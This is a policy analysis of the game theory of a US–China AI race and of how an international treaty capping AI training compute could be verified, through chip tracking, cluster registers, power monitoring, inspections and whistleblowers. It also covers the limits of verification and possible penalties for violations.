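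Katzke and Futerman infer that verification could be far from perfect. In their illustration, joint restraint is worth 10, an open race 1, racing alone 2 and restraint alone 0, so a country gains by signing if the chance of undetected cheating is no more than 90 percent. But this result depends heavily on restraint alone being only one point worse than an open race. If restraint alone were worth −20 and nothing else changed, the limit would be 30 percent. That change would not affect their argument that cheating is unattractive, but it would greatly weaken their claim about how little verification is needed.

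They also describe a case in which a government that cares only about survival would still race. Suppose Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and considers the two outcomes equally bad. Washington builds, because 10 percent is less than 20. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to 5 percent would reverse the decision, even though some chance of cheating would remain.

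### The danger of knowing too much

Agreements depend on each country knowing something about what the other is doing, and an older model suggests that such knowledge can be harmful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how many precautions to take. Its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely a disaster is. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

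Take two teams with maximum enmity, and let the possible gap in capability be twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. The formulas then give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% |

When every team's capability is known, the leader takes fewer precautions the closer its nearest rival is. With no information about capability, neither team can tell when taking fewer precautions would change who wins, and in this example the added risk isn't worth it.

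Halving the enmity lowers the 42 percent to 23. The general pattern has an exception when enmity is low and capability counts for little. In that case, it is safer for every team's capability to be public than for each team to know only its own, though it is still safest if no team knows any team's capability, even its own.

This finding does not count against verification, because the model covers only teams that are racing and cannot agree to stop. The dangerous information in the model is how close a rival is to winning, whereas an agreement requires each country to know whether the other is breaking the rules. Katzke and Futerman note that an ideal inspection would reveal only whether the rules were being broken, but that real inspections tend to reveal more. If an agreement then collapsed, each country might know exactly how close the other was to winning, and the race that followed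 could be more reckless than if neither had known. Armstrong and colleagues also saw a drawback to secrecy, which makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

### Restraint without a treaty

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who also works on AI safety, goes further than the stag hunt. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both lose if either crosses the finish line. He thinks AI that matches people at essentially all mental tasks will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. If so, a government would gain nothing by racing, because the result would be a disaster whether the other country held back (T) or raced too (P).

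Tegmark concludes that each government has a selfish reason to forbid uncontrollable AI at home, whatever the other does. Countries already test medicines and aircraft to protect their own people, without asking for anything in return. He proposes that each government do the same with AI. Companies could freely develop systems that people can control, which he calls tool AI, but would have to show with numbers that anything more powerful was safe. Once Washington and Beijing had both adopted such rules, they would share an interest in aligning them and pressing other countries to follow.

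This would avoid much of the problem of trust, because each government would be holding back for its own sake. But it requires near certainty that control would fail. If the winner has a fair chance of staying in control, P rises above S, and a country that expects its rival to race has a reason to race too. Even if Tegmark is right about the danger, the United States would still need China to stop, because American restraint would not protect Americans from a Chinese project that went wrong.

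One reader objected that people such as Amodei may think lasting authoritarian rule is much more likely than extinction. Tegmark answered that it would still be crazy for either country to build such a system without a convincing plan to control it. Both could keep improving controllable AI and deterring each other as they do now. Another reader pointed out that a controllable assistant could help someone write an uncontrollable successor, and Tegmark accepted that safety rules would have to ban fully unrestricted assistants. That makes his proposal harder to carry out, because some products that companies already want to sell would count as dangerous systems rather than tools.

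### Whether leaders would see it that way

Policymakers will decide based on what they believe these payoffs to be. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race, but they expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because nobody has experienced it. They add that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether such a system would have the aims its makers intended.

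If only one government believes in the danger, that government is in a stag hunt, where it does best by keeping the agreement as long as the other does. The other still sees a prisoner's dilemma, where it gains by cheating whatever its rival does, so it will cheat if it can. An agreement could still hold, but only if inspections were good enough to deter the sceptical government. With the numbers for ordinary rivalry, inspections would need at least an even chance of catching it.

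Leaders could also accept that the danger is real and race anyway. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could return, with officials tolerating a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind seemed worse. Leaders might also race for personal or political reasons. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* observed that superintelligence might let an individual decision-maker live almost forever instead of dying of old age. Roussel and colleagues admit that their model treats each country as a single rational actor, although an American president may care more about the next election than about a catastrophe that might come later.

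The most reasonable argument for racing is that researchers will learn to control superintelligence in time. Amodei thinks people can build it safely, and if he is right, P and T are both higher than critics suppose. But if a pause gave researchers time to make superintelligence safer, T could rise above R again, and cheating would become tempting. An agreement that both countries had signed out of fear would then need inspections good enough to deter cheating after that fear had faded.

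## How could limits on AI training be verified?

A compute cap holds only if no large cluster, meaning a group of chips that work together on one job, does forbidden training. Inspectors therefore need a complete list of large clusters and a way to tell what each one is doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the job into four tasks:

- find any large cluster that its owner has not declared
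- account for all the computing that declared clusters do
- confirm that the chips really did the work their owner declared
- check that this work obeys the rules

A government that wants to cheat has to evade only one of these checks, and it will pick the weakest. Suppose inspectors would catch hidden training in a declared data centre 95 percent of the time but would find a secret data centre only 40 percent of the time. The government would build the secret data centre, and a 40 percent chance of getting caught would be too low to deter it. With the payoffs used earlier for ordinary rivalry, the chance would have to be at least 50 percent.

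### A draft treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who want a halt that could last for decades, have written a treaty that covers all four tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose these limits:

| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
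| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve and monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B used almost five times as much compute as the cap allows, and Grok 4 used an estimated 500 times as much. Scher and colleagues chose such a low cap because nobody can predict how much training would make a model dangerous, and because developers keep learning to get more capability out of each FLOP. Companies could keep running their existing models.

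Anyone who owned a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. The limit would apply to computing power, so four chips that were each four times as fast as an H100 would reach it.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty run by a council on which the United States and China would each have a veto, with a technical body doing the daily work. A higher cap on training would involve the same steps but less searching, because small clusters would matter less. They call their numbers best guesses and accept that neither government is ready to sign.

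| Step | What inspectors observe | Who observes it | What it could expose | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count chips | Factory output, sales records, transfers | Treaty inspectors and police | Production figures and customers | Feasible now for new chips, harder for chips already sold |
| Register clusters | Location, type and number of chips | Owners report, inspectors visit | Sites of data centres, some of them military | Feasible now for large clusters |
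| Find undeclared clusters | Buildings, heat, power lines, purchases | Intelligence agencies, then inspectors | Intelligence sources, and whatever else is at a suspect site | Promising for 10,000 chips or more, doubtful below 1,000 |
| Check what chips compute | Code, data, network traffic, electricity use | Inspectors, and devices both sides have examined | Models, training data and methods | Crude methods now, precise ones in development |
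| Interview staff and protect whistleblowers | What researchers and technicians know | Inspectors from both countries | Trade secrets and the identity of informants | Feasible now, but of uncertain reliability |

### Following chips from the factory

Advanced AI chips come from very few factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculations. Two or three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could count chips at these plants and follow them through packaging, testing and assembly into servers. China's own chipmakers would need the same monitoring.

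Under the MIRI draft, a factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could track a random sample of chips instead of every one, using cameras and identity marks that are hard to copy.

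Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Investigators would have to trace them through the sales records of server makers and of chip companies such as Nvidia and Huawei. Smuggled chips are harder to trace, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. A software update could make chips report their location, but owners could refuse to install it, and a determined government could probably defeat it.

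### Registering clusters and finding hidden ones

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would hand over a register of its clusters. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers, and how they were connected. Each government would update its register at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move them into larger monitored buildings and use them remotely.

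An enemy could use such a register to choose targets. Baker and colleagues consider this risk tolerable, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

How hard an undeclared cluster is to find depends mostly on its size. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw 7 megawatts and 100,000 draw 70, before counting cooling and other equipment. The largest sites need substations and heavy power lines, and they give off heat that satellites can detect. A government could bury the power lines, but the digging would probably show up in satellite images. It could also hide the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter.

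The researchers rate satellites as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 or more H100s and somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000, but do not count on them for clusters of 100. For smaller clusters, investigators would depend on sales records, visits and informants. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not the results of trials.

Either government could request a challenge inspection of a site that intelligence agencies suspected. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval, and officials could meanwhile watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year.

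A serious weakness of the draft is that every member of the council must agree to a challenge inspection, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. A veto would still be informative because, as Baker and colleagues note, the other side could presume that a government which refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation.

### Snapshots of a model in training

A data centre looks the same from outside whether its chips are training a permitted model or a forbidden one. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to tell the difference afterwards:

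1. From time to time, each chip's built-in software saves a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory. The snapshot contains some of the model's weights, which make up most of its parameters.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their logs.
4. For each snapshot, the developer has to produce a training record that explains it.
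5. The two sides check together that training from this record would really have produced the snapshot.

The developer could do much of this without revealing the model, by giving inspectors hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file. Once the developer had handed over the hash of a training record, it could not later substitute a different record, because the hashes would not match.

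A genuine record of a training run would show how many parameters the model had and how many tokens it was trained on, which is enough to estimate the training compute. The record would also show whether the developer used forbidden data, and inspectors could test what the finished model can do.

Random sampling favours the inspectors. If a forbidden run used a fraction f of a country's chips and inspectors checked n chips, their chance of picking at least one chip from that run would be about

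1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a prohibited training run used one chip in ten, inspectors would need 44 checks to have a 99 percent chance of finding it. If it used one in a hundred, they would need 459. These figures assume that every chip is on the register and saved at least one accurate snapshot during the run.

Those are demanding assumptions. Shavit acknowledged that many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features, and presented the scheme as a design with unsolved problems. One is that developers could forge records. Repeating a training run may not give exactly the same numbers, so inspectors have to accept a close match, which a developer might be able to fake. Baker and colleagues say preventing this will require further tests.

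### Monitors inside and outside the chip

Monitoring from inside the chip could give inspectors the clearest view of training, because the chip would record which code and data it had used. Some chips already have secure boot, which is supposed to stop them from starting with unapproved software. Some also have confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their private data without either seeing the other's. The chip then signs the result to prove which program it ran.

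Both features have a poor security record. Intel reported that 55 flaws came to light in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these and similar technologies. Manufacturers usually cannot fix hardware flaws in finished chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Inspectors could instead attach devices to chips that are already in use. A network tap copies some of the data that chips send each other, and a sensor measures something physical, such as the electricity they use. These devices can be simple enough for both governments to examine thoroughly, but inspectors have to infer what the chips are doing from the data the devices collect.

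One method is to compare the work the chips appear to have done with the work their owner declared. If a cluster used more electricity or time than the declared jobs needed, the owner might have been hiding other work. The comparison will never be exact. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed does about 10²⁶ operations in a month. If inspectors could account for only 95 percent of that, the owner could hide 5 × 10²⁴ operations a month, which is a twentieth of a 10²⁶ cap but five times the MIRI cap. Baker and colleagues think attached devices would suit the early years of an agreement best, before more efficient methods make small amounts of hidden computing more dangerous.

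Network taps could be more precise. The strongest version would have to capture all data sent between the chips, which would require redesigning some of the advanced equipment that connects them. The owner would also have to leave the data unencrypted or share the key.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative study, Harack, Trager and colleagues also see more promise in attached devices than in new chip features. They think engineers might design, build and install such devices within several months. A new chip feature would take years to reach a large share of the AI chips in use.

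The Oxford team would combine monitoring with a neutral data centre that both countries build and guard. While a developer trained a model, hardware in its own data centre would produce hashes of the code and data. The developer would later encrypt the originals and send them to the neutral centre. Computers there would confirm that the code and data matched the hashes, run the other country's tests on them and release only the results.

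This would keep the tests secret as well as the model. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives two reasons to keep tests secret: a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who had seen the questions could train a model to pass without making it safe.

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues concluded that governments could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers could spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Their forecast still depends on governments paying for the work. Baker and colleagues found that in early 2025 hardly anyone was working on most of the technical problems they identified.

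### Trials in 2026

Some of that work has since begun. Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated confidential computing with private data from more than one organisation. Each organisation could inspect the code before it ran and keep its data hidden from the others. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use this method at scale today for commercial models. He would not rely on it to protect state secrets, because the United States or China might well be able to break it.

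On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system that reruns work done on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips fitted with network taps. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has attached monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers so that a government-funded team can try to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. Amodo gives no results for either project.

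Researchers have made progress in detecting AI training from its electricity use. During training, chips repeatedly process a batch of data, exchange results and adjust the model, and their power use rises and falls with this cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses the Viterbi algorithm, a statistical method, to find that rhythm, even after many attempts to disguise it. When training runs are long, a test based on repeated measurements catches most of the disguised ones within a day.

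A test that detects most training runs within a day would be fast enough to interrupt a run that lasts for weeks, though it would miss some runs. It also cannot distinguish permitted training from forbidden training, so it would be most useful in a data centre whose owner had agreed to do no training there.

Other researchers also rely on physical measurements. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses them to identify what kind of work chips are doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares the electric current a chip draws with the work its owner declared. It cites recordings from H200 chips with episodes of training hidden inside the ordinary work of answering users, one way a developer might cheat.

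*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would hash and time-stamp all the data entering and leaving a data centre. If inspectors asked, the owner would have to show that the declared work matched this traffic. The proposal is close to what the Oxford team called for. However, it is only a schematic design and does not deal with undeclared clusters.

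### What inspectors could do without new technology

The MIRI draft could take effect before any of these devices was ready. Inspectors would have continuous access to declared data centres, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify. The technical body could also order slower connections between chips. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than running an existing model does, so a data centre with slow connections could still serve its users but could not train large models.

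Scher and colleagues called their treaty technically sufficient in November 2025, four months after the Oxford team had found that rules on data-centre computing were not yet verifiable. The conclusions differ partly because the Oxford team was looking for methods that would protect even very sensitive secrets, whereas Scher and colleagues' MIRI draft tolerates more exposure and disruption. A strict limit can also be easier to verify than a mild one, because it is easier for inspectors to confirm that a chip is off than to confirm what a running chip is computing.

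For any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to show the technical body all its training code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present and sign off, so an American company would need a Chinese inspector's approval. The inspectors could not take any data away, but they would remember what they had seen.

Military and intelligence data centres could get less intrusive inspections under the draft treaty. That would make it easier for both governments to accept, but it would give either one an obvious place to hide violations. Better technology might eventually replace some inspections. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop built-in monitoring that could withstand a capable government.

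### Researchers and whistleblowers

Frontier projects employ many people who might reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the technicians who build and maintain the data centres.

Inspectors could begin interviewing such people without any new technology. To protect trade secrets, the two governments could agree in advance on a narrow set of questions. Baker and colleagues suggest that staff meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them. The MIRI draft would forbid retaliation, cancel any non-disclosure agreement that stopped people from reporting violations, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. It does not include rewards, because governments might think their citizens were being paid to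 betray them.

Nobody knows how well interviews and whistleblowing would work against a government that chose a small, loyal group and watched its members closely. The number of people who could talk may also shrink as AI does more of the research. Harack and colleagues think these methods could support an agreement but are too unreliable to be its foundation.

The MIRI draft depends heavily on such methods because it restricts research as well as training. It would restrict research on training general-purpose models more efficiently, on spreading training across unmonitored sites and on better AI chips, since advances in any of these could undermine the limits on compute. Research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis could continue.

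Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, which might be few enough to track. American and Chinese officials would interview them, monitor where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that inspectors could look for new methods in the code of monitored training runs. They could also check the training data, for example with software that detects AI-written text if the rules limited training on such text.

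These checks would catch a researcher who tested a forbidden idea on a monitored cluster, but they would be much less likely to catch a few people developing it on ordinary computers. The research limits are therefore probably the hardest part of the treaty to verify.

### How much time would inspectors have?

An H100 running at 40 percent of its maximum speed does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. The length of a training run is

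days = training compute ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per chip per day)

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore take about 290 days on 10,000 H100s, or about 29 days on 100,000. Newer chips are faster and shorten the time in proportion. For a 2026 chip, this table uses a speed four times that of an H100, a round number for illustration rather than the specification of a particular chip.

| Number of chips | 10²⁴ FLOP on H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP on 2026 chips | 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s | 10²⁶ FLOP on 2026 chips |
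| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 290 days | 72 days | 79 years | 20 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 7 days | 8 years | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 17 hours | 290 days | 72 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 days | 7 days |

Scher and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation, which makes an H100 about 2.5 times as fast as this report assumes. Sixteen H100s, the most that an owner could keep unmonitored, would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP on their figures and five years on this report's.

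Catching a prohibited training run while it is under way is much better than catching it afterward because, as Shavit pointed out, the developer can copy the weights without anyone noticing once the model exists. Shavit's own scheme would look for violations over the past few months. It could deter a government that feared exposure, but it might not stop a run in time.

Suppose a government trains a model at a secret site, and the other side needs 30 days to discover the site and another 30 to get the run stopped. With 10,000 H100s, the run would be stopped about 230 days before it reached 10²⁶ FLOP. With 10,000 chips about four times as fast, the margin would be 12 days. With 100,000 chips of either kind, the run would reach 10²⁶ FLOP before it could be stopped.

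A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP gives inspectors far less time to catch a training run before it breaks the rule. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach the cap in three days, but the MIRI draft gives a government five days to answer an accusation. To reduce this problem, Scher and colleagues propose registering the largest clusters first. Clusters of 10,000 or more H100s would be registered on the first day, those with 1,000 by day 10 and those with 100 by day 100. By their estimates, the last two deadlines are about as long as clusters of those sizes would need to reach the cap.

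Breaking a low cap, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, would not by itself give a country a decisive advantage. Many existing models used more compute than that, so a country that cheated would probably have to go well past the cap to get ahead of them. With 10,000 H100s, it would take three days to exceed the cap but 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The other country would therefore have time to respond after the first violation, although better training methods would shorten that time.

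With 100,000 of the faster chips, even a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take only a week. Inspectors would then be more likely to discover the project before training began, while the government was still collecting chips, building the site and connecting the power.

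## What would verification miss, and what would happen if a cheat were caught?

The estimates of how long inspectors would have to catch a forbidden training run assume that a dangerous model will always need the same amount of compute. It will probably need less each year as training methods improve, so a fixed compute cap would permit increasingly capable models.

### How fast a cap loses its force

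Researchers disagree widely about how fast the training compute needed for a given ability is falling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study in which it fell two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. That is probably the best single estimate from 2026, because it tries to cover every stage of training, but its author says it might change from one day to the next. These figures don't measure the price a customer pays per task.

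The highest and lowest estimates measure somewhat different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates progress of only about 1.6-fold a year, but it holds data and model size fixed, which leaves out much of what developers have improved. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute needed to match an earlier model's ability. Matching an ability is easier than reaching it first, so the sixtyfold figure probably overstates how fast a cap would stop preventing models more capable than any that exist.

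| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a 10²⁴ FLOP cap would permit after three years, in today's compute | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6-fold | 4 × 10²⁴ | Slightly less than Qwen3-235B |
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | Almost twice Qwen3-Max |
| 10-fold | 10²⁷ | Twice Grok 4 |
| 60-fold | 2 × 10²⁹ | Over 400 times Grok 4 |

The MIRI draft treaty lets its members keep lowering the cap in response. At tenfold a year, they would have to lower it from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²³ after one year and 10²² after two. An owner could keep 16 H100s without monitoring. Those chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only six months to reach 10²³ and 18 days to reach 10²². So the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall too, which would bring inspectors into many more buildings.

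Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that if this trend continued until one consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model, governments could no longer control AI through compute. Barnett, who helped write the MIRI draft, thinks restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research as well. Those limits would be hard to verify and would stop useful work along with dangerous work.

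Some evidence suggests that a compute cap would slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and data. Both bring larger efficiency gains in larger training runs. Epoch AI reports that in the paper's experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* infers that the apparent gains would have been much smaller if developers had not kept increasing their compute, which a cap would prevent.

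Relying on this would be risky because the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to 10²³. Epoch AI also notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

### Chips at undeclared sites

A government with enough hidden chips could ignore the cap. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from an inventory of about 20 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, not evidence that one exists, and the missing chips could be scattered among thousands of owners.

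Some of them are probably in China. Scher and colleagues' range of 100,000 to a million smuggled H100s is compatible with that ceiling. Feith (2026) told the US Senate Banking Committee in June that recent news of smuggling and loopholes suggested "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology had reached China.

Any single hidden site would probably hold far fewer than a million chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s and their cooling, and missed every site that used less. Smaller data centres have much the same cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets. If a government tried seriously to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out one with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think one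 at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Baker and colleagues also concede that inspections could miss a well-hidden site with good security.

Intelligence agencies would probably do better than these figures suggest, since they have informants and better satellites. By December 2026, Epoch AI had used public information to locate data centres with an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, although the true share could be from 30 to 79 percent. But better chips will make the search harder. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that computing per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site that can house the equivalent of 10,000 H100s today could house 40,000 in three years.

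Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how large a secret site could be, but not how soon anyone would notice it. The time it would have to stay secret is easier to estimate. Training Grok 4 would take 100,000 H100s almost five months. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which would put the largest runs of late 2026 at about ten times the compute of Grok 4. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s would need almost four years to match one of those runs, and longer to beat the models its rival already had.

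If training became ten times as efficient over the next year, the same site could then do the job in five months. Every improvement in training methods shortens the time inspectors have to find the site, so limits on research would help them even if they never found another hidden chip.

If inspectors tracked all new chips from the factory, they would only have to find the hidden chips that existed when the agreement began. The number of hidden chips will grow the longer the two governments wait. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is rising 2.5-fold a year, and some of those chips will probably go missing too.

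### Reinforcement learning and automated research

Developers build a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. This later stage can make a model much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

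A cap on total training compute would count both stages, and the MIRI draft separately limits further training of older models. But reinforcement learning is hard to monitor because the model spends much of its time producing attempts at tasks, which can look like answering users when observed from outside the data centre.

A limit on pretraining loss would miss reinforcement learning altogether. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Companies would agree on a series of limits, and none would cross the next one until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. A loss limit has an advantage over a compute cap because loss measures what training has achieved. A more efficient method would bring a company to the limit sooner but would not let it build a better predictor than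 the limit allowed.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks. Companies held back in pretraining would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. A further obstacle between the United States and China would be that inspectors can estimate FLOP from chips and electricity, but to measure loss they would have to test the model itself on text its developer had not seen.

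OpenAI's figures also suggest that caps may be weakening faster than older estimates imply. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs also reduce loss, so this doesn't show that methods are improving seven times as fast. But most efficiency estimates come from models built before the acceleration.

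Companies can also get more out of a finished model by letting it work on a problem for longer. Barnett points out that if dangerous results required a great deal of computing, they might be possible only on large clusters that inspectors were already watching. But a model that can do AI research could look for better training methods on a cluster too small to monitor, because running a frontier model takes only a few chips, while training one may take 10,000 to 100,000. Rules for human researchers would do little to prevent this.

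A government also could not easily reverse a mistaken decision to allow such a model. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and training leaves copies on many chips. Barnett thinks nobody yet knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone.

For these reasons he wants governments to act before anyone trains a model that can automate AI research. In August 2026 he would still have let companies run their existing models freely, because he did not consider them catastrophically dangerous. A month later, Amodei wrote that AI systems across the industry had begun to help build their successors. If Amodei is right, an agreement signed now might have to cover what companies use their models for as well as how they train them. Checking use would be far more intrusive than capping training, and it would require the kind of access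 that Amodei wants to give outside evaluators. A cap might still help, because automated researchers may need ever larger training runs to make fast progress. Epoch AI considers the evidence for this shaky.

### Distillation

Distillation can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities and took 3 percent of the compute. An agreement with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would leave in use older models that had taken hundreds of times as much compute. Developers could distill those models and get much closer to their capabilities than one would expect from the cap.

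In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. One US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese AI had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

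Anthropic wants Washington to disrupt Chinese distillation to preserve the American lead. Distillation threatens a lead more than it threatens an agreement, because it helps a follower get closer to a model that already exists. A country that wanted to break out of an agreement would need a better model than any its rival had, so it would have no stronger model to copy.

Distillation could make an agreement harder for Washington to accept, because if American companies stopped at a common cap, Chinese companies could use it to catch up without breaking the cap. The two governments could ban the distillation of each other's models, and inspectors already examining training data could look for answers copied from the other country's models. They would probably miss some, but a violation would do limited damage because distillation could not take a country far beyond the models both sides already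 had.

### What could an honest country do about a violation?

Amodei wrote in January that there was no real way to enforce a deal. Barnett thinks a large part of the problem is that leaders might be unwilling to commit to harsh penalties in advance. But he expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own companies would also be worried enough to punish a violator.

| Penalty | Who could use it | How soon it would work | Main weakness |
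| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic sanctions | Both countries | Months or years | They hurt the country that imposes them |
| Cutting off chips | Mainly the United States and its allies | Gradually | China loses little if it cannot buy the chips anyway |
| Resuming development | Both countries | Quickly, if the data centres are intact | It restarts the race |
| Sabotage | Any country that can find and reach the project | At once, if it succeeds | It could start a war |

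Scher and colleagues suggest sanctions mainly for other countries that refuse to join. A coalition that included both the United States and China could put enormous pressure on a smaller country. Sanctions would be a weaker threat between the two, because each could retaliate and a secret project might finish before the economic damage forced its government to stop.

Cutting off chips would hurt the project itself. A violator could keep the chips it had, but world sales of AI computing power are doubling about every nine months, so its share of the world's computing power would shrink quickly unless it could make its own chips. But this threat depends on China having access to American chips, and Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls, which would leave Washington little to cut off. If an agreement let China buy American chips for monitored data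 centres, Beijing would have more to lose by cheating, but advocates of an American lead would object because it would also have more chips to cheat with.

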